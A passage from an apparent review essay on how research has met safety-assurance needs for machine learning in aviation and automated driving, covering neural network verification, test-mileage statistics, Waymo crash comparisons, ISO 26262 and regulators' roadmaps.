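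The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The properties to be verified for it concern small changes to individual photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of the sky, so the ability to prove safety has grown less than network size.

### What certification gained

An assessor who receives a proof from one of these tools needs a reason to believe it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner had one such answer and Vibecheck had none. But the correct answer is generally unknown in advance, so a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

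Verification tools could produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, as Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017. Ladner and colleagues still describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition, although research on it is growing. Such proofs might help certification more than another large increase in speed would.

Aviation authorities did take an interest in formal verification. The 2023 ForMuLA report by EASA and Collins Aerospace treated formal methods as an efficient way to meet the objectives in EASA's concept paper. Collins had also submitted a benchmark to the 2022 competition, based on networks that predict the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. The company wanted verification researchers and the aerospace industry to interact more, and the benchmark's description now cites ForMuLA.

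Engineers know how parts wear out, so they can write down sensible properties for these networks. Some of the benchmark's properties limit how much the prediction may change if a few readings are off by 5% to 40%. Others require the prediction to move in the right direction when conditions change, or to stay within an expected range. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17. This is evidence that verification can handle some aviation networks much larger than those of ACAS Xu.

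There is less evidence that the work has changed the systems used on aircraft. In 2017 the networks were an early prototype, and ACAS Xu development had so far focused on the table. In 2024 the MLEAP Consortium still aimed for a network that would completely fit the tables, which suggests that the tables remained the reference. That doesn't show what the standardised system uses, but there is no record of an approved ACAS Xu that relies on a verified network.

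A developer may be able to combine the two. Airbus has worked on a hybrid design that pairs networks with a safety net. In principle, the aircraft could use a network wherever a proof holds and keep the table for the rest. If 5% of the table had to stay (an invented figure), the system would need about 100 MB plus the networks. The switch would also be simple to build, because the computer would only have to compare a few numbers with fixed limits. The monitors in DARPA's programme had the much harder task of detecting whether a camera image was familiar.

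### Why the proofs do not carry over to a camera

For ACAS Xu, a developer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. With made-up limits, and \(s\) for the score of an advisory, a property like the third might read

$$500 \le \rho \le 600, \quad -3^\circ \le \theta \le 3^\circ \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_{\text{clear}} > \min_{a \ne \text{clear}} s_a,$$

where \(\rho\) is the distance in metres and \(\theta\) the angle. The lowest score wins, so the right-hand side means that the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict".

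A runway finder's inputs are pixels, and there is no such formula for "this image shows a runway". Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, the size used in the taxiing proof, can take about \(10^{308}\) forms. Almost all of them are meaningless speckle, and nobody can specify exactly which ones show a runway. If a developer could write that formula, it could be used to find runways directly, and there would be little need for a network.

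Faster solvers don't help with this, because the specification they are supposed to check is missing. Researchers have had to use substitutes, and each covers less than an assessor needs.

One substitute is a small region around a known image, as in most of the robustness properties MLEAP could verify. The MetaRoom benchmark is more realistic because it uses camera movements instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. But its typical movements are a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft landing at 60 metres a second covers in less than a fifth of a microsecond.

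Provable robustness also tends to come with poor accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and were trained so that a tool can verify them. The most accurate network classified 85% of the test images correctly. Another classified 84% correctly, and for 66% of the images, the highest share among the networks, a tool could also prove that no change of up to 2 grey levels out of 255 would alter the answer. For changes of up to 8 levels, the highest accuracy was 58% and the highest proven share was 35%.

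Another substitute is an image generator, as in the taxiing proof. In the benchmark with the car ahead, a generator draws the scene from a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Tools can solve the camera problem for such large networks because this reduces it to five inputs.

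The best tools proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted twelve. A counterexample is hard to interpret, because the estimator may have estimated the distance wrongly from a good image, or the generator may have rendered the car at the wrong distance. A proof is little better, since it shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. As with taxiing, it doesn't cover scenes that the generator can't produce, so the specification is still incomplete.

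The 2021 taxiing network, combined with its image generator, has also become a competition benchmark. The competing tools check whether the network's output stays close to a simpler mathematical approximation. This can be useful for analysing the controller, but it doesn't establish anything about real runways.

VNN-COMP also covers networks without the aircraft that responds to them. A separate competition covers how the network and aircraft behave together (Sasaki et al., 2026).

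### Who was steering

People building ACAS Xu identified the gap that *Reluplex* addressed. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote the 2016 paper on compressing the system's table, and they co-wrote *Reluplex* with others the next year. Intel paid for part of the work, and *Reluplex* acknowledges comments from someone at the Federal Aviation Administration, so a regulator's staff at least knew about it. But this first attempt to fill the gap came within about a year of the compression paper. It appeared in February 2017, more than a year before York's list of barriers and three years before EASA's roadmap.

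That is fast compared with the other cases, and no assurance body had to identify the gap. But the problem was unusually manageable in this application because the networks were small and engineers could describe the inputs in numbers, so it would be unfair to expect work on cameras to move as quickly.

Other researchers then found uses for the method that had little to do with drones. By October 2017, *DeepSafe* was using Reluplex to check whether small changes to an input could fool a network. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), by members of the Reluplex team, focused on verifying larger networks. Scopus lists 1,327 citations of *Reluplex*, the paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues.

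The competition let the field set its own agenda. The teams that build the tools vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of them choose it. This keeps the problems within reach of the tools, but regulators have no vote. The teams also have reasons to favor problems that separate good tools from bad ones, whether or not those problems matter for safety.

The Relusplitter benchmark takes old verification problems, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. This is a sensible way to compare tools for which the originals have become too easy. But the harder version gives an assessor no new information, because the network's behavior has not changed.

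Assurance needs still have some influence. DARPA's ANSR programme, the successor to Assured Autonomy, helped fund the work on the 2026 competition report, and the Collins benchmark won a place in the main track. Unlike York and EASA with their lists, Collins turned part of its evidence gap into networks and properties that a solver could run, so verification researchers could work on aviation's problem without reading aviation guidance.

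## The test-mileage problem for self-driving vehicles

The most obvious way to find out whether a self-driving car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. This test doesn't require a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, which the ACAS Xu proofs would need before they could be applied to a camera. But people crash so rarely per mile that it takes a very long time to get a meaningful result. In April 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that it would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years, according to Fortune (2016).

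RAND identified this gap from outside the assurance field, since it neither certifies cars nor writes safety standards. Its figure of 11 billion miles soon reached assurance research, though, when Neema quoted it in 2017 slides for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with a car that never fails during testing. If the car has a probability \(p\) of a fatal failure on each mile, and the miles are independent, it gets through \(n\) miles without one with probability \((1-p)^n\). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below \(p\), the developer needs enough miles that a car with rate \(p\) would have got through them only 5% of the time:

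$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show statistically that self-driving cars are no deadlier than that, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one, or two months for the same fleet.

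The test requires 275 million miles if no one dies during it, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Either way, passing shows only that the car is probably no worse than the average driver.

Showing that it is better takes far longer, because the developer has to tell two small rates apart. Suppose the car's true rate is 20% lower than the human one. Over 275 million miles human drivers would cause three deaths on average and the car 2.4, and luck would easily hide the difference. With \(\lambda_h\) for the human rate and \(\lambda_c\) for the car's, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

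$$n = \lambda_c \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_h - \lambda_c}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion miles}.$$

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Without the 0.842, the required distance falls to 5 billion miles, but a car that is 20% safer then has only a 50% chance of passing. With both terms included, detecting a 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles.

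The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so a much safer car needs far fewer test miles. If the car causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. The formula would give 177 million, which is fewer than a car that causes no deaths would need, because it uses an approximation that works only when there are about 30 deaths to count. The estimates in the billions therefore apply to cars that are modestly safer than human drivers. All these figures also assume that the car stays the same for all the miles, which is not true if the developer changes the software during testing.

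Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods. They suggested several, including scenario testing, simulation and accelerated testing, and hoped their figures would serve as a benchmark for judging them.

### Scenarios and their catalogue

Most miles of driving are uneventful and reveal little about how a car handles an emergency. In scenario-based testing, engineers test the car directly in the situations that matter. The best-known example is PEGASUS, a German project on automated motorway driving that ran from January 2016 to 2019. It began three months before RAND published its report, so the report cannot have prompted it.

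Engineers describe a scenario in increasing detail. For a car that cuts in from the next lane, this might go as follows:

1. They describe it in words: another car moves into the lane just ahead.
2. They give each quantity a range, say a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 40 km/h.
3. They pick values for one test, such as a gap of 12 metres and a difference of 25 km/h, and run it in a simulator or on a track.

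Turning the results into a crash rate takes one more piece of information, namely how often each kind of scenario occurs. If type \(i\) occurs \(f_i\) times per mile and the car crashes in a share \(c_i\) of those cases, then

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_i f_i\, c_i.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that another vehicle cuts in closely once every 10,000 miles and the self-driving car crashes in 1 of every 10,000 cut-ins. Cut-ins would then cause one crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash would support the claim that the car crashes in at most 1 in 10,000. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter that many cut-ins on the road.

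An assessor has to accept that the simulator behaves like the road, that the frequencies are right, and that the catalogue is complete. A scenario missing from the catalogue adds nothing to the sum, so a developer who overlooks scenarios gets a better result. The 30,000 runs must also resemble the cut-ins that happen in traffic, and runs spaced evenly across a grid of test values don't. PEGASUS produced a method and a database of motorway scenarios, which help an assessor see what a developer tested but do not provide a crash rate. The statistical side was still contentious when *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) appeared.

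### Making danger common and correcting for it

Accelerated testing estimates the crash rate by making rare dangerous events more frequent, then correcting the result for that change. The most prominent version is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*. The team trained the simulated drivers around the test car on real driving data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, they removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light.

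The correction is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. An example with invented figures shows how it works:

1. In real traffic, somebody runs a red light in front of the car at 1 in 100,000 junctions, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is one crash per million junctions.
2. In an ordinary simulation, a tester would need about 100 million junctions to see 100 crashes.
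3. In the accelerated simulation, somebody runs the light at every second junction, so 2,000 junctions produce 1,000 offenders and about 100 crashes.
4. Each crash counts only for the ratio of the real frequency to the simulated one, which is 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002.
5. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or one crash per million junctions, as it should be.

The tester got the same answer using one 50,000th as many junctions. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. If the same speed-ups applied to testing for deaths, RAND's 11 billion miles would fall to between 110,000 and 11 million. They might not apply, because the simulator would also need a model of which crashes kill people. The team also tested real cars on a motorway track and an urban one, using augmented reality to supply the traffic. The method had therefore reached a trial on a realistic system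 seven years after RAND's report.

Feng and colleagues describe the acceleration as free of bias, which is correct relative to the simulated traffic. The assumption for an assessor to examine is the 1 in 100,000 rate of red-light running. If people actually run red lights twice as often, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and extra runs will not reveal the error. An event missing from the driving data will never come up in the tests. If the accelerated traffic produces an event too seldom, the method is still right on average, but most individual tests will miss the event and underestimate the crash rate.

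Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, used this line of work for something close to an independent inspection of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, they tested it in simulation and on Mcity's track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios.

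The unsafe scenarios are a more valuable result than the crash rate. A week of ordinary test drives would reveal that a car crashes every 330 miles, so the crash rate doesn't test the method where an assessor needs it, on cars that crash less often than people do. Checking the estimate for those cars would take millions of real miles.

### Starting from what the developer already knows

RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car's safety before its first mile. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, objected that a developer usually has some evidence from design and verification. Their paper is the clearest response to the gap as RAND stated it, because it starts from the infeasible mileages in earlier analyses. Their method, Conservative Bayesian Inference, combines the design and verification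 evidence with road miles. It requires only a few statements about prior confidence and otherwise makes the most pessimistic assumptions those statements allow.

In a simple version, an assessor is confident to degree \(\theta\), before any road testing, that the car's death rate is no higher than some ambitious goal \(\varepsilon\). The claim to support is that the rate is no higher than the human rate \(p\). The most pessimistic assumption puts all the remaining doubt just above \(p\), where it is hardest to rule out. After \(n\) miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

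$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta) e^{-pn}}.$$

If the goal is a tenth of the human rate, 95% confidence takes the following mileage:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

With 50% prior confidence the method needs slightly more miles than RAND's calculation, and with 95% it needs no driving. The saving comes entirely from the prior, so an assessor should ask what justifies it. For a car with a learned pedestrian detector, that would have to be evidence of data coverage, generalisation and robustness, the same evidence that EASA and York found missing. A developer with a strong safety case could avoid hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but if the safety case has a gap, the prior confidence \(\theta\) depends on the missing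 evidence.

The prior allows for a death rate of exactly zero. A death during testing would rule that out and, in the worst case, eliminate the prior confidence. To keep that confidence, the assessor would also have to accept a lower bound on the car's death rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the extended version of the work, sets out additional conditions for applying the method to vehicles and reports that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

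Zhao and colleagues studied software updates separately by fitting reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests. These models estimate how quickly a program improves as its developers fix it. There were too few crashes to use, so they counted disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. Cautious test drivers take over early, so a trend in disengagements may partly reflect changes in how cautious the drivers were. Researchers are still studying what conclusions such records can support, for example in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

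### What Waymo's cars have done

In the meantime, Waymo's driverless taxis were covering the miles. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million without anybody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's figures, from Waymo, compare crashes with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Crashes, Waymo against expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
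|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

(The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use an exact Poisson calculation on those counts and treat the benchmark as known, so they cover only luck in Waymo's own crashes.)

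The counts include every crash in which something touched a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault. Seven were injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The weakest result is for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. These collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures, but no journal has reviewed those figures.

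The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo can't use the mileage data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

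Outsiders have checked parts of this. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* counts 736 reported crashes, of which 22% were likely to be reportable to police and 64 happened in autonomous mode. If the 68% is based on those 64 crashes, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

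San Francisco is harder to explain because it has the smallest reduction of the three largest markets in the IIHS study, at 35%, but the largest of any city in Waymo's injury figures, at 90%. The two sources cover different outcomes and years, and Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to police. Waymo's own injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles between cities, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the variation between cities in Waymo's percentages therefore comes from differences in their human drivers or their police records.

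Streetsblog's main complaint, in its headline, is that the human bar is "way too low". The average driver includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and a company selling rides might reasonably have to beat a sober professional. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims offer a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, on which Waymo collaborated with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The comparison with the newest cars doesn't isolate sober drivers, but it does show that Waymo's advantage isn't due to old vehicles without modern safety equipment.

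These rates can be calculated only because Waymo publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage and works for every company that files federal crash reports. This comparison can show that a fleet has an unusually small share of intersection crashes, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash far too often.

### Deaths, new software and new cities

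Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly RAND's minimum. Human drivers would cause 2.96 deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's fatality rate is no higher. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

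The three crashes in the worst category are good evidence that serious harm is rarer, but weaker evidence about deaths, because applying them to deaths assumes that whatever prevents serious injuries prevents deaths in the same proportion. Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, though an assessor who relies on the results must again trust a simulator. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

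New software is a bigger difficulty. Waymo pools the miles from every release because splitting them would widen the confidence intervals. A bad release last week would hardly change the pooled figures, even though more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026 (the total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025). To show that a new release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles on it without a serious injury. At the pace of early 2026 that would take about four weeks, and the public would be sharing the road with the release throughout. UL 4600's safety performance indicators have the same limitation. Showing that a release causes fewer deaths would take well over a year with no software updates.

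A fleet also has very few miles in a city it has just entered. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 15% chance of having none. The IIHS study found a crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate, from a similarly small sample. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record doesn't cover driving in snow.

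### Which evidence arrived first

The three research methods were available before the first peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless crashes with human rates, which came out in 2024, eight years after RAND's report. PEGASUS ended in 2019, the year Zhao and colleagues published, and Feng and colleagues published in March 2023. The Waymo comparison covered 7.1 million miles and already showed 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Unlike the three methods, the fleet's injury record doesn't require an assessor to accept a simulator or somebody's prior.

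However, the fleet data could not have supported the decision to start. Waymo bases each release on a safety case and on tests before deployment, including a comparison of how well the software and an attentive, sober driver avoid collisions. It describes the crash record as validation after the fact. Waymo therefore deployed its cars based on a kind of evidence that researchers were still trying to make statistically sound, and the company itself judged that evidence sufficient. The 271.3 million miles exist because Waymo put its cars on public roads before anyone had closed the gap. If it had been wrong and the cars had only matched human drivers, they would have had about 55 more crashes with a serious injury or a death over the same miles.

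## What literature reviews and regulators say about the match between research and assurance needs

Seven hand-picked cases can misrepresent how often assurance gaps and research are linked. They can make the link look common if they include a named gap with a famous line of research, or rare if companies keep their research private. Counts that cover a whole standard or literature provide a partial check, as do regulators' statements about what they lack.

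### The techniques in ISO 26262

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, went through the software part of the car industry's main safety standard technique by technique. It lists 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual software units. They assumed that a learned component would be one such unit and sorted the 34 by whether each would still work:

- Some techniques carry over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Testing at boundary values is one. Fault injection works too, since an engineer can break a network's links or change its weights at random.
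- Others need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, colleagues go through a program together, and they can't do that directly with a network's weights.
- About 40% don't apply at all. The rule against multiple uses of a variable name makes sense for a program but has no equivalent in a trained network.

Forty per cent of the 34 techniques is about 14, which is less than a fifth of the 75 if programmers write everything above the unit level in the usual way. That gap is smaller than complaints about certification might suggest. But the count weights every technique equally, and losing the rule about variable names matters very little to an assessor. The highly recommended techniques that carry over directly also apply mostly at the lower levels of the standard's four-level risk scale, so the developer of a high-risk system such as an emergency brake would find less help than the average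 suggests.

The standard also assumes that software is divided into units, but an end-to-end network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, with no separate units for lane detection or path planning. Salay and colleagues advised against allowing such designs under the standard, because most system safety techniques depend on dividing a system into units.

Salay and colleagues' most serious finding, which the count leaves out, is that ISO 26262 assumes developers fully specify what a component should do, while a training set is always an incomplete specification. For pedestrians, a complete specification may be impossible in principle. Salay and colleagues credit this point to a 2012 German conference paper, and they cite a 1996 paper on what a safety standard for neural networks should require. So people had described parts of the gap long before 2016. They attribute the later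 growth in research to the popularity of deep networks and the surge of interest in self-driving cars, which suggests that describing the gap was not enough to prompt that growth.

They recommended that the standard state the intent of each technique, so that developers could meet it in another way, and that it accept partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A developer can use that specification to filter out false detections, or check after training that the network satisfies it. As an example of such a check, they cited *Reluplex*, the tool for verifying ACAS Xu's networks, which had appeared seven months earlier.

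### What later work took from the analysis

Two of the same authors, Salay and Czarnecki, gave the most direct response in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). They adapted each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for supervised learning and proposed extra requirements where they found gaps. They hoped this would help others identify research opportunities, but they also said many of the ideas came from research that they and others were already doing. They then followed one of their own recommendations by writing a paper on partial specifications.

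Other people used the analysis to organise development. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) cites the 2018 report and a paper on adapting the standard by Englund, who also worked on the Swedish industry workshops. These citations show that a small community worked on the subject, but not that anyone outside it built a new verification method because 14 techniques had failed to apply.

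The 2017 recommendations also included widening the definition of a hazard to cover harm from interactions between people and the vehicle when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, the standard that now covers hazards without malfunctions, was already under development, and Salay and colleagues cited it. Its title, "safety of the intended functionality", has since become the name of a research topic large enough to have its own review, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025). This is decent evidence that a standard can organise research, though researchers may have relabelled some work they would have done anyway.

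### What the reviews count

In a systematic review, researchers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance, then report how many papers meet them. One such review of research on certifying machine learning covered 2015 to 2020 and identified 217 papers, on topics that included robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification and safe reinforcement learning. None of those five topics is mainly about whether the data cover the conditions of use, although EASA listed such coverage among the three guarantees it asked for.

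*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) is more relevant to this question because it first identifies challenges to certification, then surveys the literature for methods that can solve them. This order is more useful to an assessor than a list of popular topics because it can reveal a challenge that hardly anyone has worked on.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) give the most detailed recent count in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. They searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed work from 2020 to mid-2025, selected 46 studies from 916 results, and sorted them into eight families of methods. Some families compute every output a network can give for a range of inputs, while others monitor the system in operation or block unsafe actions.

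One study typical of the 46 runs several verification tools in parallel. Each tool calculates limits on every neuron's output that are guaranteed to hold but wider than necessary, and the method keeps only the range where they overlap. If one tool shows that a neuron's output lies between 0 and 5, and another shows between 2 and 7, the output must lie between 2 and 5. The calculation for the next layer uses this narrower range, so the final limits are tighter than any of the tools would have given alone.

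A second study, by Meyer, computes limits on a network's output when both its weights and its inputs are uncertain. The method could in principle cover the rounding of weights when a developer converts a network to run on an aircraft's computer. EASA wants the model verified again after this step, among others, so the research may fit a regulator's need whether or not Meyer had the regulator in mind.

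All eight families check or enforce a property that somebody has already written down, so they don't supply the missing specification for camera images. Newcomb and Ochoa report that the methods struggle with large models, connect poorly with training and have had little real-world validation. Much of this work has been published but has not moved much further towards usable evidence.

In aviation, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have made learned components compatible with conventional development assurance up to Level C for a few uses, including a network that classifies runway signs. That is one level above what Dmitriev and colleagues reached in 2022. The paper also cites a systematic review of certification approaches, which concluded that no single method is enough at every level because formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on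 the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives.

*Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (2026), a wider review, still recommends using more varied data sets to improve generalisation and developing certification frameworks, although EASA had been publishing on both for six years.

### How far to trust a count

The count of 46 studies depends heavily on how Newcomb and Ochoa searched. Their search of the publisher Springer's library returned 705 papers, so they filtered them by title, which left 135. Those 135 supplied 22 of the 46 studies. If 3% of the 570 discarded papers were relevant, the review missed about 17 more.

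The review also excluded work without original experiments and work published outside journals, conferences and workshops. These criteria are normal for a research review, but they exclude reports like MLEAP's and guidance like AMLAS, where much of the work closest to assessors appears. Counting only the 46 studies would therefore underestimate the field's response to assurance needs.

The number of studies stayed roughly steady over the period, with the most in 2023 and the fewest in 2020. These counts are too small to rule out an effect from the guidance EASA published in 2021 and 2024. The 46 studies over five and a half years average about eight a year, and chance alone would move a yearly count by about three in either direction, so a rise from eight to eleven would be hard to distinguish from chance.

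A topic can also attract many papers without being important. Researchers can publish quickly on a problem that comes with public data and a score to beat. To show that images cover a real operational design domain, they first need a real domain and a great many images. Papers on robustness to small pixel changes could therefore keep appearing for years while assessors wait for something else. Paper counts can also mislead in the other direction, since one good paper might close a gap that fifty others had left open.

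To detect steering in such counts, a reviewer would have to compare topics that a regulator named with topics it didn't, before and after the regulator named them. Suppose papers on data coverage rise from 10 to 30 a year after a regulator names that gap. If papers on some unnamed topic rise from 100 to 300 over the same years, the whole field has tripled, and naming the gap probably made little difference.

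Papers that cite a standard in their introduction differ in how much their research depends on it. The study that combines verification tools would change very little without the citation. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) takes its research problem from EASA's Issue 2, because it sets out to supply evidence for particular objectives in that document.

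To meet those objectives, an applicant has to show that verification left no safety gaps anywhere in the operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes (hypercubes) and checking that each has enough data and that the model behaves stably there. The boxes multiply as the combinations in AMLAS do. Ten parameters with five ranges each give almost 9.8 million boxes, and a developer may need many images in each. The paper calls this a significant engineering hurdle and proposes a method for overcoming it. It easily passes the tests on dates and citations, and it came out in April 2026, five years after EASA named the challenge in its first draft.

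### What British regulators asked for

In September 2024 the University of Manchester hosted six British regulatory and assurance bodies, responsible for workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report what the bodies said about robots that inspect places such as railway lines and radioactive rooms. The bodies wanted proof that the description of the operating conditions is complete and correct, and explanations of how the system makes decisions. They also raised the availability of suitable benchmarks and standards, and the group that discussed the railway robot said the lack of these complicates approval.

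As evidence, they expected a mixture of simulation, physical tests and trials in restricted environments before wider use. A safety case should cover what the robot does after a failure as well as in normal operation, and state its assumptions about the surroundings. The developer should also show that:

- operators can really intervene when they need to
- the safety system is independent of the AI
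- the robot can recover from malfunctions, and its equipment stays reliable in harsh conditions.

Much of the evidence that the bodies requested is ordinary safety engineering, which a better proof about a neural network would not supply. They didn't name formal proof among the types of evidence, although it could count as part of the "verification and validation" they requested. They repeatedly stressed explainability, which was outside the scope of Newcomb and Ochoa's review.

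The report has limits as a statement of regulators' needs. It groups the answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so readers can't tell which came from the Civil Aviation Authority. The hosts also concluded that reusable templates for assurance cases would help. They may well be right, but they were not neutral, because they were developing such templates themselves.

### The FAA's roadmap

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took this up later than EASA. In February 2023 an advisory subcommittee repeated its call for a detailed, phased research roadmap (FAA briefing, 2023). It asked when the agency would issue guidance on certifying systems of different criticality, on different kinds of training and test data, and on updating models in already certified systems. It called other regulators' roadmaps, without naming any, "vague, ambiguous, and not useful to the industry". The same objection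 could also be made to York's list of barriers.

The FAA released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* on 24 July 2024. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes it as a 31-page "living document" with seven guiding principles and no real surprises. The section on safety research takes up about two pages. According to an FAA summary (2024), AI safety research should support means of compliance, much the same thing that EASA's Issue 1 had left unfinished. The summary also distinguishes learned AI, which stops learning before use, from AI that keeps learning in operation, and describes a plan to rely on existing regulation as far as possible.

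The regulators don't all want the same evidence, so a researcher would have to choose which ones to serve. The British bodies included fairness and ways for people to challenge a decision, while AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) notes that the FAA, unlike EASA, left ethics out of its roadmap.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers an American research project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The project began before the roadmap existed, so the roadmap can't have prompted it. The team evaluated existing verification methods and runtime assurance. It recommended new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. The final report came out in June 2026, 21 months after the project ended.

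### Where research and needs meet

Set side by side, the reviews and the requests match best where somebody can already write the requirement as a formula:

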